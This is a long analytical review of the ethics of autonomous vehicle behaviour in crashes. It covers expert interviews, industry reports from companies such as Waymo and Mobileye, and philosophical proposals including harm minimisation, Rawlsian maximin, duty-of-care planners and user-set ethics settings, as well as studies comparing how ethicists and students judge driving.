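If designers decide how AVs behave in collisions, some of them will feel responsible for deaths. Of the 24 Swiss experts in *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024), twelve accepted that they would bear some moral responsibility for this behaviour, and five said they had none, though some of the five did not work on motion planning. Nine held the manufacturer responsible. One thought that blaming a 23-year-old programmer would be like blaming everyone who worked on the atomic bomb, but made an exception for programmers who take shortcuts with safety. Another said that engineers have a duty to speak up about danger even when their employer forbids it.

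The researchers then asked whether the experts' own moral views would be a suitable guide for programming a car. Two said yes, four were unsure and eight said no. One AV programmer would refuse to program any response to a dilemma without clear guidance.

Milford and colleagues conclude that the experts' moral frameworks are poorly developed and recommend ethics training. They note that only one expert had reached a moral view by structured reflection, while 11 traced theirs to their upbringing. This is weak evidence, since most people would probably mention their parents if asked where their morals came from. An engineer who hesitates to impose personal values on millions of strangers may also be showing good judgment.

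Seventeen of the experts wanted an ethical framework for programming AVs, and 14 thought a mix of groups, such as industry, government, academics and the public, should write it. They disagreed about whether it should be law. One feared that companies would use a law to attack their competitors, but also thought self-regulation was weak. Another expected any Swiss statute to be obsolete by the time parliament passed it. A third thought some companies would ignore anything less than a law.

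However, written principles may not be enough for a programmer. The principles in ISO 39003, an international standard on AV ethics published in 2023, include showing "respect and kindness to other road users". *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025), a paper led by Waymo researchers, calls the standard's principles laudable but says they "provide little guidance for practical application".

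### What companies say in public

Companies have written a lot about safety and very little about dilemmas. For *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and colleagues searched 86 reports from 29 companies that had permits to test AVs in California in June 2020. They found no trolley cases, only mentions of rare "edge cases" that the companies test in simulation. None of the reports discussed fairness or discrimination, but several acknowledged that crashes would still happen.

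Nuro, which made delivery vehicles with nobody inside, came closest to describing a dilemma. It said that in an unavoidable collision, its vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its cargo, which was easy to promise because the cargo was groceries.

Intel, which owns the Israeli driving-technology company Mobileye, took a different approach. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model sets mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance and responding to danger, and whoever breaks them is to blame for a crash. Intel said that a car using the model would always brake in time for a pedestrian, unless the pedestrian was running at superhuman speed. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies generally seemed to be designing for the lowest possible liability. A promise never to cause a crash is worth having, but it covers only crashes that are the car's fault and leaves open what the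 car should do when someone else's mistake leads to two bad options. Mobileye's technology chief said in 2023 that there is "no way to guarantee absolute safety", according to the company.

These reports were written for investors, customers and regulators, so they show the views companies wanted to be seen to hold. Ford and Intel both called a report *A Matter of Trust*. More recently, Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate that the company's mission is to be "the world's most trusted driver" (Peña 2026, *Written Testimony*).

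Waymo has since offered a fuller account of good driving, which it calls "Drivership". According to Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025), a car drives well if it does what society thinks road users ought to do, which may differ from what they usually do. For example, people expect some drivers to be drunk but believe all drivers should be sober. The standard covers courtesy as well as safety. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues connect it to the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject.

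This improves on the older reports because it makes the company answerable to the people around the car as well as to its customers. But it gives little help where society's expectations conflict, and Waymo's introduction does not mention crash dilemmas.

Expectations can also conflict with the law. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo's cars now cross a double line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. The Basel expert who feared an endless list of exceptions might object to this one. But a company can test an exception for everyday traffic over millions of miles and withdraw it if necessary, which it cannot do with an exception for fatal crashes.

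### What professional drivers notice

Researchers have seldom asked people who drive for a living about self-driving cars, although these drivers know the road better than most engineers. For *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles* (2022), Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues interviewed four American truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers between December 2019 and March 2020. All nine brought up safety. The truck drivers worried about how an autonomous vehicle would make decisions in bad weather, and one could not imagine it coping with whiteouts in Wyoming. An Uber or Lyft driver thought that human intuition worked better when pedestrians run into the road, and that pedestrians might not realise the car had no driver.

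They also noticed things that crash dilemmas leave out. A driver can step in or call the police when one passenger threatens another. Some passengers want somebody to talk to. The truck drivers worried about losing their jobs, and one was angry that people who had never been in a truck were making the rules.

Experts in earlier research had suggested that driving jobs are "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy", so losing them might be good if other work was available. None of the nine drivers agreed. Dubljević and colleagues say this disconfirms the experts' claim, but nine volunteers are too few to settle the matter, especially since people who hate driving have often quit. Most of the drivers also expected automation to be at least ten years away, but robotaxis have arrived sooner in many American cities. Still, the drivers' complaint about being ignored is fair, since the Basel experts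 rarely included drivers when they listed who should write an ethical framework.

### Are crash dilemmas too rare to matter?

Engineers often say that dilemmas will hardly ever happen. Of the 24 Swiss experts, nine called collisions a major ethical challenge, but six thought dilemmas would be too rare to take seriously. According to a World Economic Forum article (2018), most engineers and lawyers working on AVs considered the trolley problem a distraction at best. For a real dilemma to occur, a driver must see a collision coming in time to consider other paths. There must be only one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and the driver must still have time to take it. These conditions seldom occur together, because a car that has time to choose between paths can usually brake instead.

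Milford and colleagues repeat the usual answer, that rare events become common when cars drive billions of miles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a true dilemma occurs once in a billion miles. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, studied Waymo's first million miles without a driver, which the company completed around the time of the Basel interviews. The chance of even one dilemma in those miles would have been one in a thousand. Over the 200 million miles that Waymo had passed by 2026, it would be nearly one in five. If AVs drove all of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans travel by road each year, they would face about 3,000 dilemmas a year. An engineer in 2022 could reasonably expect never to see a dilemma, but that expectation would not hold for a national fleet.

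Cars still need a policy for unavoidable collisions, even if these are rare. Manufacturers say that they program cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems. But as Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* points out, a car in such a collision will do something, whether or not anyone chose it.

A better objection is that the dilemma is badly posed. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that focusing on it distracts experts from other design choices that matter far more morally, and philosophers make versions of this argument too. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects instead that society should be planning for a world in which no car kills anyone. It was replying to Waymo's co-chief executive, who had said of a first death caused by one of the company's cars, "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when'",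 as Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready for One of Its Cars to Kill Someone* reported.

Both objections are good reasons to spend most of the effort elsewhere, for instance on how much room a car gives a cyclist, but neither justifies keeping the car's behaviour in a dilemma secret or leaving it to chance. A company can disclose this behaviour without ranking human lives. The Munich researchers published what their planner minimises when no acceptable path is left, and a commercial developer could do the same, at least for any part of its software that still follows explicit rules.

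## What do philosophers argue the car should do?

Philosophers have defended at least five answers: the car should cause as little harm as possible, avoid endangering people who are not already in danger, do its best for whoever is least likely to survive, protect the people who did not create the risk, or simply meet the duties that traffic law already places on every driver. Many of these arguments rely on imaginary crashes, and some philosophers doubt that such cases are very relevant to cars.

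### Do trolley cases bear on real cars?

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a self-driving car carrying five passengers. A heavy truck leaves its lane and comes straight at them. The collision will kill all five unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian.

Nyholm and Smids argue that the resemblance between this case and Foot's runaway tram is misleading. The person in a trolley case decides alone and may consider only a few facts. A car's response is a policy that citizens, lawyers, engineers and manufacturers have to agree on, and they can consider whatever seems relevant. They also have to settle who will be responsible for the result, a question that trolley cases leave out. The car has only estimates of the truck's speed and load and the road's grip, and the truck driver might brake at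 the last moment or the pedestrian might jump clear. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would not let the car kill the pedestrian for certain to save five others might accept a 1% chance of killing him.

In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" and argues that the hard questions come from mundane ones, such as how cars should behave at a crosswalk. These questions affect everyone in a city, so the city has to agree on the answers.

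Keeling (2019) gives the fullest defence of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that no car will ever face one, but argues that a simplified crash can still isolate a moral factor, just as physicists learn about real gases from the ideal gas law although no ideal gas exists.

Keeling argues that something besides the amount of harm must matter, probably the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the crowd. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the crowd will be unhurt. If only harm mattered, the car would have to ram him, but Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake. The example supports his argument even if such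 a skid never happens.

Keeling has a similar answer on uncertainty. In standard decision theory, the value of an action is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its moral value and adding the results. Trolley cases help to determine the moral values, which the calculation requires.

This shows that the cases are relevant, but it makes dealing with risk look easier than it is. Suppose a designer concludes from a trolley case that the pedestrian has a right not to be killed. If that right outweighs every benefit, the formula forbids even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing him, which brings back the freezing robot problem. If the right has a finite weight, the formula treats a 1% chance of violating it as exactly a hundredth as bad as violating it for certain. A trolley case can't show whether that is correct, because the death in it is certain.

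Himmelreich objects that trolley cases suit software with explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks that learn from data. Keeling agrees that this objection is decisive against anyone who wants the car itself to work through a trolley case. The car may not even detect how many people are in front of it, let alone estimate their chances of survival. Keeling concedes slightly too much here, since the Munich planner follows explicit rules and estimates a risk for each road user it detects. But Keeling's alternative is sensible. Philosophers should explain what makes one action better than another, and engineers should use that explanation when they design and test the car, whatever software it runs.

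Himmelreich's remaining argument is that people disagree deeply about morality, so society needs a political compromise rather than a philosopher's solution. Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept the rules for cars, but argues that acceptance is not enough. If a majority chose an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it.

The critics are therefore right that engineers should not program a car with a list of verdicts on trolley cases, and that a poll about such cases cannot settle a fleet's policy. But the cases can still be used to test a principle. Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that a lack of realism does not by itself make a case worthless. A critic has to identify a difference between the case and real driving that makes it wrong to infer from one to the other. Philosophers have not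 agreed on this, and Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, still described the value of the comparison as controversial.

### Cause the least total harm

A car that minimises harm would swerve away from the truck and hit the pedestrian, because one death is better than five. This rule is attractive because it counts everybody equally, inside the car or outside it. Self-interest also supports it. Someone who knows they will be one of the six people in the crash, but not which one, has a five in six chance of being a passenger and will want the car to swerve.

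The best-known objection to minimizing expected deaths is that it would make a car hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) credits this objection to the philosopher Patrick Lin. Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, and the one with a helmet has a 70% chance of surviving while the other has a 40% chance. Hitting the first would cause 0.3 expected deaths and hitting the second 0.6, so the car hits the cyclist who took precautions. These survival figures are invented, but the result is the same whenever the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive.

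A consequentialist can answer this by judging the policy instead of the single crash. If cyclists learn that a car forced to hit one of two riders will hit the one wearing a helmet, some will stop wearing helmets, and more will die in ordinary accidents, which are far more common than dilemmas. The policy that does the least harm in the long run may well be one that ignores helmets.

The case of the skidding motorcyclist is harder to explain away. A consequentialist could accept that the car should ram him, which most people would find appalling. Or they could count killing as worse than letting die, but then they are no longer just minimising harm.

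The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, one of the researchers behind *Exceptional Driving Principles*, told Stanford HAI that no system could make this calculation in an instant, because nobody knows how the other people will react or what a particular impact will do. A car can't predict these things exactly, but it can make rough estimates, for example that a slower impact does less damage, and that may be all a harm-minimising car needs in most crashes.

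### Keep danger away from people who are not in it

The elderly pedestrian on the pavement is in danger only if the car swerves. Hübner and White (2018) argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that harm minimisation leaves this out. They distinguish people "involved" in an impending crash from those "uninvolved", and would let a car minimise harm only within limits that protect the uninvolved.

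One justification they offer relies on the difference between negative and positive rights. A negative right is a right that others not do something to you, such as kill you, while a positive right is a right to their help. The pedestrian has a negative right not to be run over. The passengers have, at most, a positive right to be rescued from the truck, and most people think the negative right is stronger. This would also explain the Basel expert's point about doctors and organs.

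But the same distinction gives a different answer when the car itself is the threat. Foot thought that her tram driver could steer towards the single workman because the driver would kill somebody either way, and killing five is worse than killing one. A self-driving car with failed brakes, heading for five people on a crossing, seems to be in the same position, because carrying on would kill them rather than merely let them die. So a defender of rights has to know where the danger came from before deciding what the car may do.

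Defenders of rights also disagree with each other. Keeling discusses the philosopher Frances Kamm's principle that killing one person can be permissible if the event that kills them also saves a larger number, but not if killing them is only a means to saving the others. The principle rules out ramming the motorcyclist, since the impact on him is what protects the crowd. It seems to allow swerving away from the truck, because the pedestrian's death does nothing to help the passengers. Hübner and White's distinction supports the opposite conclusions.

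Risk is a bigger problem for this view than for the others. The right cannot be a right against all risk, because then no car could drive past a pavement. The car must be allowed to take some chance of hitting the pedestrian to save five lives, but neither the distinction between rights nor Kamm's principle determines how large that chance can be. It is also unclear who counts as uninvolved on a busy road. Nyholm and Smids note that the person at the switch in a trolley case is safe, whereas almost everyone in traffic is already in some danger.

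### Help the person with the worst chance

Derek Leben wanted a rule that treats people as equals without adding up their interests. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Leben (2017) took one from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls asked what principles self-interested people would agree to from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position they would have in society. He argued that they would use maximin, which means choosing the option that leaves the worst-off person best off.

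Leben's car does this with chances of survival. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post on the paper, works through an example. The car can brake and hit four pedestrians, giving each a 0.05 chance of surviving, or swerve into a wall, giving its passenger a 0.01 chance. In each case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. The lowest chance is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so it brakes and hits the pedestrians, regardless of how many people are on each side. The expected number of survivors is then 1.19, compared with 3.97 if it had swerved. If the two low figures were swapped, the car would swerve.

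When the lowest chances of survival are equal, the car sets them aside and compares the next lowest, and it chooses at random if the options are still tied. The result can depend on how many people it sets aside at a time. Suppose that one action will certainly kill one person and spare five, and the other will kill the five and spare the one. If the car sets aside one person at a time from each option, the second-worst-off person lives under the first action and dies under the second, so it saves the five. If it sets aside everyone with the tied value at once, only survivors remain on both sides, and it chooses at random.

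Maximin is attractive because it never lets the car sacrifice someone merely for being outnumbered. The rule is most plausible when the injuries differ in kind. In an example from University of Colorado teaching notes, breaking two people's arms is better than killing one person. Under maximin, breaking two hundred arms would still be better.

When applied to chances of survival, however, the rule can require an enormous sacrifice for a tiny gain. Suppose ten people are in danger and the car has two options.

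| | One person's chance of surviving | Each of the other nine | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 8.93 |
| Option 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Maximin picks option 2 because its lowest chance of survival is 0.03 instead of 0.02. This choice raises one person's chance by one percentage point, but nine people who would almost certainly have lived will almost certainly die. If the ten people's fates are independent, there is a 74% chance that nobody survives.

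Leben's general reply to examples like this is that any moral rule will sometimes give a counterintuitive answer if a machine follows it consistently. In *Ethics for Robots*, he goes further and argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested creatures, and that engineers should work on that problem directly instead of copying the moral psychology that evolved to deal with it. On this view, our horror at option 2 is weak evidence against that option.

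Even a purely self-interested person who feels no horror at option 2 has reason to reject it. With an equal chance of being any of the ten, they would have an 89.3% chance of surviving under option 1 and a 3% chance under option 2. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning against Rawls, arguing that people behind the veil would choose to maximise average well-being.

A follower of Rawls can refuse to assume equal chances, because people behind the veil have no idea how likely they are to end up in any position. But Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only if people care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives carry risks they could hardly accept. Here the guaranteed minimum is a 97% chance of death, so people would care a great deal about doing better, and the worst position under option 1 is barely any worse. Rawls also meant maximin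 for the basic institutions of a society, and specifically denied that it applied to small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

*Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) traces the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls to an assumption about rational choice called continuity. According to this assumption, if one outcome is good, one middling and one terrible, some gamble between the good and the terrible outcome is exactly as attractive as the middling one. A person can reject continuity where basic liberties are at stake, and refuse any chance of slavery, however small, in return for more money. Rejecting it is much harder in traffic, because anyone who crosses a road to buy a newspaper has accepted a small chance of death for something far less valuable than life, and in the ten-person case the gain is survival.

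A more promising defence starts from what each person could say to the others. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, examines Rawls's idea that fair terms of cooperation should benefit people compared with a benchmark of equality. Here the benchmark is option 2, which divides the chances equally. Choosing option 1 instead benefits nine people but puts the tenth below the benchmark, so he can fairly ask why he should be made worse off for their benefit.

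This is probably the best argument for option 2, but it is not strong enough. The tenth person would lose one percentage point under option 1, while each of the other nine would lose 96 under option 2. Any one of the nine has a far stronger complaint than he does, so a contractualist can reject option 2 by comparing people one at a time, without adding up their losses. Contractualism does not need maximin and is more convincing here without it.

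Leben could also repair the algorithm by treating small differences as ties, since no car can measure survival chances to the nearest percentage point. With a margin of 0.05, the car would ignore the gap between 0.02 and 0.03, compare the next-worst-off people, and choose option 1. But if everyone's chance under option 2 rose to 0.10, the gap would exceed the margin and the car would choose option 2 again, even though it has one expected survivor and option 1 has nearly nine.

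Maximin has the helmet problem too. In the earlier example, the lowest chance of survival is 0.7 if the car hits the cyclist with the helmet and 0.4 if it hits the other, so the car would again hit the careful cyclist. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that dilemmas are too rare for this to discourage people from taking precautions. He may be right about incentives, but that does not make the choice fair to the cyclist.

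### Protect people who did not create the risk

If a driver runs a red light, it seems fairer for the driver to bear the consequences than for a bystander to. Rafiee's Australian respondents had a similar intuition when they protected a law-abiding cyclist from a car avoiding jaywalkers.

If the car should steer harm towards whoever is at fault, it needs to know far more than it can see. The Colorado teaching notes compare a driver who turns the wrong way up a one-way street by mistake with one who does so to put people in danger, though their cars move in the same way. Someone who appears to be breaking the law may be a doctor who is legally allowed to speed to an emergency. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, adds that fault is a matter of degree, since someone driving slightly over the limit is surely less morally liable to be harmed than someone playing chicken. A child who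 runs after a ball has created a danger but deserves no blame.

Death is far too harsh a penalty for jaywalking, even for an adult who is clearly at fault. Fault also often gives the car no reason to favor either the passenger or the pedestrian. When a boulder falls or the brakes fail without warning, neither has done anything wrong.

A weaker version of the principle is easier to defend. The car must never target someone for being at fault, but it also must not save a person who caused the danger by shifting that danger onto someone who didn't cause it. To follow this rule, the car only needs to know who is already in its way.

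### Keep the driver's duty of care

Gerdes, D'Amato and colleagues at Ford turned something like this weaker principle into requirements for a motion planner. They regard traffic law and the court decisions around it as a social contract. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care towards each road user, not to work out the best result for society, and it sometimes excuses breaking a traffic rule to prevent greater harm. A Texas appeals court, for instance, held that leaving a lane is not an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

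Their central rule is that the car may not breach its duty of care to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. The planner keeps a minimum distance around the car, which they call the duty of care envelope and which depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. If someone enters this space and a collision is imminent, the planner first looks for a path that avoids the collision, keeps the minimum distance from everyone and obeys the traffic code. If there is none, it drops the distance requirement for the person in danger, but for nobody else. Next, it considers paths that break the traffic code, but only those that bring no new person into the envelope and end safely. If all of these fail, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the impact, still without involving others.

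D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian who steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line to avoid the pedestrian. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane, brakes fully and hits the pedestrian at whatever speed remains.

One advantage of this approach is that the car does not have to estimate who would survive, so whether someone is wearing a helmet does not affect its decision. Another is that the car does not redirect a collision toward people who had nothing to do with it. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that people who follow the rules would "have nothing to fear" from such cars. That is too strong, because sensors and brakes can fail, but people can understand the promise and hold a company to it.

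The weakness of this approach is that it does not account for how bad each collision would be. Suppose the car could save the pedestrian by scraping the side of the oncoming car at low speed. It would not do so, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however minor. It would not even pass the oncoming car without touching it if the gap were smaller than the envelope. People would thank a human driver who scraped a door to save a child. D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles do not guarantee the best outcomes, and that too wide an envelope could prevent a useful evasive manoeuvre.

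The law does not clearly require this strictness either. Under the Florida jury instructions that D'Amato and colleagues cite on necessity, the legal defence for breaking a law in an emergency, jurors consider whether the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues deliberately replace that comparison with a simpler test of whether there is a collision. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, also draws on the law of necessity, but to address the choice between different harms.

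The rule gives less guidance when two people step out together, as in the blind-bend case that the Basel researchers put to their experts. Both are already in danger, so hitting either one endangers nobody new, and the car still has to take some path. The rule also has a deeper problem. According to D'Amato and colleagues, social contract theory implies that ethics requires only that we follow our legal duties. If so, a legislature that reduced the care drivers legally owe to cyclists would also reduce what drivers morally owe them, which is hard to believe. The duty of care is a sound default for a car, but the law that defines it needs moral scrutiny.

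### Should the owner choose?

Philosophers who disagree about the right rule can still ask who should choose it. Nyholm (2018) opens *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* by asking whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". The best-known proposal for individual choice comes from the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, who described an "ethical knob" in 2017. The knob runs from altruistic, where the car favours other people over its passengers, to egoistic, where it favours the passengers. In the middle, the car gives everyone's life equal weight.

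The knob allows for moral disagreement and leaves a life-and-death decision to someone whose own life is at stake. The law is often lenient towards people who save themselves in an emergency, but it is less clear that a manufacturer deciding for a stranger years in advance should benefit from this leniency. With the knob, the user makes the choice and takes on some of the responsibility.

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2016 that personal settings would leave everyone worse off, because drivers would face a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray and serve five years each, though they would have served only two if both had stayed silent.

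Egoistic settings have the same structure as the social dilemma Bonnefon and colleagues described. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a common setting that minimises harm, and that this would serve each person's own interests.

This is a good argument against letting people choose the egoistic setting, but it depends on people both riding and walking. With the invented figures used earlier for that dilemma, someone who rides everywhere would face a yearly risk of 1 in a million if every car minimised deaths, and none if every car protected its passengers. She has no selfish reason to accept Gogoll and Müller's rule. To include her, they would have to ask her to choose as if she did not know who she was. Hübner and White reject an argument of this type because it leaves out the difference between people who are involved in a crash and people who are not.

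The prisoner's dilemma also does not show which common rule the state should choose. Any rule would solve it if it left people safer than they would be if every car put its own passengers first. The rule could minimise deaths, for example, or forbid cars to shift danger onto bystanders.

Nyholm and Smids also argue that letting owners choose their cars' settings would itself be a collective decision, so it would not avoid the need for agreement. They add that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate, which could make the roads less safe. For example, two cars approaching head-on each need to predict which way the other will swerve.

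A government could compromise between the two proposals by banning the egoistic half of the knob's settings and letting people choose from the altruistic half, if engineers could solve the coordination problem. People may risk their own lives for others, but they have no similar right to put others at risk for their own benefit. Even the altruistic settings would need limits, because a parent who chose one would also be choosing it for a child in the back seat.

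## Do ethicists and ordinary people judge the same driving differently?

Ethicists and ordinary people seem to judge everyday driving in much the same way, though no study has properly shown this yet. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, 457 professional ethicists and 146 students judged similar traffic stories, and both groups' opinions depended most on whether the driver was a good person. The drivers were human and nobody died, so the stories are closer to everyday driving than to the fatal dilemmas of the Moral Machine.

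### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

The researchers built their stories on the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which holds that people judge a situation by evaluating three things together: the character and intentions of the person involved (the agent), what that person does (the deed), and what results (the consequence). Dubljević, Sattler and Racine explain in *Deciphering moral intuition* (2018) that the three parts match virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, although most people who judge this way have never studied these theories. In traffic, a good deed means following the rules of the road.

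People should find the situation acceptable if all three parts are good, and should not if all three are bad. Mixed cases are harder. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the example of a drug dealer who drives carefully to get a bleeding child to hospital, but the child dies.

The group's main test case is much milder. A mother, described as either caring or abusive, is driving her child to school in a hurry. The traffic light ahead turns yellow, and she either stops or speeds up to get through before it goes red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because the car has a minor accident. Varying these three details gives eight versions of the story.

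Each ethicist judged one of these versions and one version of a second story. In the second story, a man who is either kind or cruel to a stray dog drives a cat to the vet and either obeys or ignores a stop sign. About half of the ethicists read the stories, and the rest watched them as short computer animations. They rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10, first for themselves and then for society. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

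### What the ethicists and the students thought

The ethicists were scholars who had submitted work to a prominent bioethics journal. Nearly 4,000 were invited and 796 took part, but the researchers removed 339 for skipping too many questions, giving nearly identical answers throughout, or looking like bots.

Stories with a good driver scored 5.49 on average, and stories with a bad one scored 3.10. Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap between good and bad drivers was large (d = 1.21). A good outcome had a medium effect (0.53), and keeping the rules had almost none (0.07).

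The near-zero average for rules is misleading, however, because it combines two opposite results. Ethicists who watched the animations rated rule-keepers 1.66 points higher than rule-breakers, while those who read the text rated them 1.37 points lower. The outcome also changed ratings by nearly two points in the text, but by almost nothing in the animations.

The students watched their stories in a room with a 360-degree screen. Each judged 15 clips from five stories, including the two that the ethicists saw. Character again had a large effect (d = 1.16), while rules and outcomes each had a small effect (d of about 0.3). The table shows how many points each good feature added to the average rating. The first column comes from Pflanzer's earlier survey of 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, and the last column shows the students' personal ratings.

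| | Philosophers, text (2025) | Ethicists, text (2026) | Ethicists, video (2026) | Students, 360-degree video (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Keeping the rules | 2.7 | −1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Good outcome | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both groups watched the driving. The students seem to have cared about half as much about rules as the ethicists did, and somewhat more about outcomes. But Cecchini and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether the groups really judge driving differently. The students saw more stories and more versions of each, on a far bigger screen. They also never saw a version in which everything was good or everything was bad.

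The ethicists also gave almost the same rating for themselves as for society, while the students were about half a point more lenient when they spoke for themselves.

Character probably matters less on the road than it did in these stories. The bad parent abuses her child and the bad pet owner is violent towards a dog, and participants had to consider all the circumstances in their ratings. A low score may therefore express disgust at the abuse and have little to do with the driving. Cecchini and colleagues accept that such strong cues may have inflated the effect. They suggest that a self-driving car's driving style, such as how sharply it accelerates or whether it is courteous at a junction, could take the place of character, but none of the participants judged a car like that.

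The stories also include how the journey ended, whereas a car has to choose before the outcome is known. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that knowing the ending makes judgments prone to what philosophers call moral luck. Speeding up for a yellow light looks more reckless after a collision than after an uneventful trip, though the driver took the same risk both times.

### The puzzle of the broken rules

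The first two columns of the table should be similar, since the 2026 study used only slightly adapted versions of the 2025 texts and recruited similar readers. The numbers for character and outcome at least go in the same direction, but those for rules differ by about four points on a 1-to-10 scale.

In 2025, rule-keeping mattered most. In the yellow-light story, a caring parent who stopped scored 7.8 on average, and an abusive parent who sped up scored 2.9. An abusive parent who stopped scored 4.7, almost the same as the 4.6 for a caring parent who sped up.

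Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the reversal. They suggest that readers may have thought a missed stop sign trivial compared with cruelty or a crash. That could explain why readers ignored the rule, but not why they preferred drivers who broke it. The stop-sign story is also a weak measure. In 2025 it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ratings, compared with 49% for the yellow-light story, and Pflanzer and colleagues left it out when they re-tested their results. It was used again in 2026, when half of the ethicists' ratings came from it. Until somebody repeats the text version or rechecks the data, which the researchers have offered to share, neither figure reliably shows how much ethicists care about traffic rules.

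### Do ethicists of different schools agree?

In their first study, Cecchini and colleagues found that ethicists who favour different moral theories converged in their judgments of everyday traffic, and they conclude that it should be feasible to design cars around those shared judgments.

The evidence for this comes from a questionnaire in which participants said how much it matters to them, when they judge a situation, whether the people in it have good motives, respect rules, or cause happiness or suffering. The researchers used the answers to class nearly every ethicist as a virtue ethicist, a deontologist or a consequentialist. If the ethicists' theories shaped their judgments, the deontologists should have reacted more strongly than the others to a broken rule, and the consequentialists more strongly to a crash. No such difference was statistically significant in either year.

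But a difference that researchers fail to detect may still exist. Showing that one group reacts more strongly than another takes far more participants than showing that people react at all, and each ethicist judged only two stories. For the students, Cecchini and colleagues calculated that the data favoured "no difference between theories" by about 63 to 1. They report no such calculation for the ethicists, although the claim of convergence depends on them.

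The labels are doubtful too. The answers fitted the assumed three-part pattern poorly, with an error score of 0.12 where statisticians usually want 0.08 or less. The researchers also standardised the scores, comparing each ethicist with the other ethicists. This almost guarantees groups of similar size, and the three groups had 149, 146 and 142 members. Someone may also be labelled a deontologist for caring about rules a little more than colleagues do, even if they care more about outcomes than about rules.

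The 2025 labels were worse at sorting people by theory. That year's "virtue ethicists" put more weight on rules than the "deontologists" did (5.47 against 5.15 out of 7) and more weight on consequences than the "utilitarians" did (5.93 against 5.53). They seem to have agreed with everything. If the labels do not sort people by theory, it is not surprising that people with different labels make similar judgments.

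Oddly, the students classed as deontologists rated rule-keeping slightly lower than rule-breaking. This may be because the study left out the all-good and all-bad versions, so two out of three rule-keepers were bad people, compared with only one out of three rule-breakers.

Even a solid finding of this kind would show only that ethicists' disagreements do not follow their theories, and they might still disagree a great deal. Judging from the effect sizes, individual ratings typically fell about two points from the average for similar stories, and Pflanzer and colleagues found more variation within each theoretical group than between the groups. Agreement is also easier when the stakes are low, since no major theory objects to a caring parent who stops at the light and gets to school on time.

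### When lives are at stake

Trolley cases are a harder test because the theories do conflict on them. In autumn 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers who publish in English, more than half of them working in the United States, completed an online survey about the main questions of their field. One question was about Foot's dilemma, in which a switch can divert the trolley from five people to one. Another was about the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

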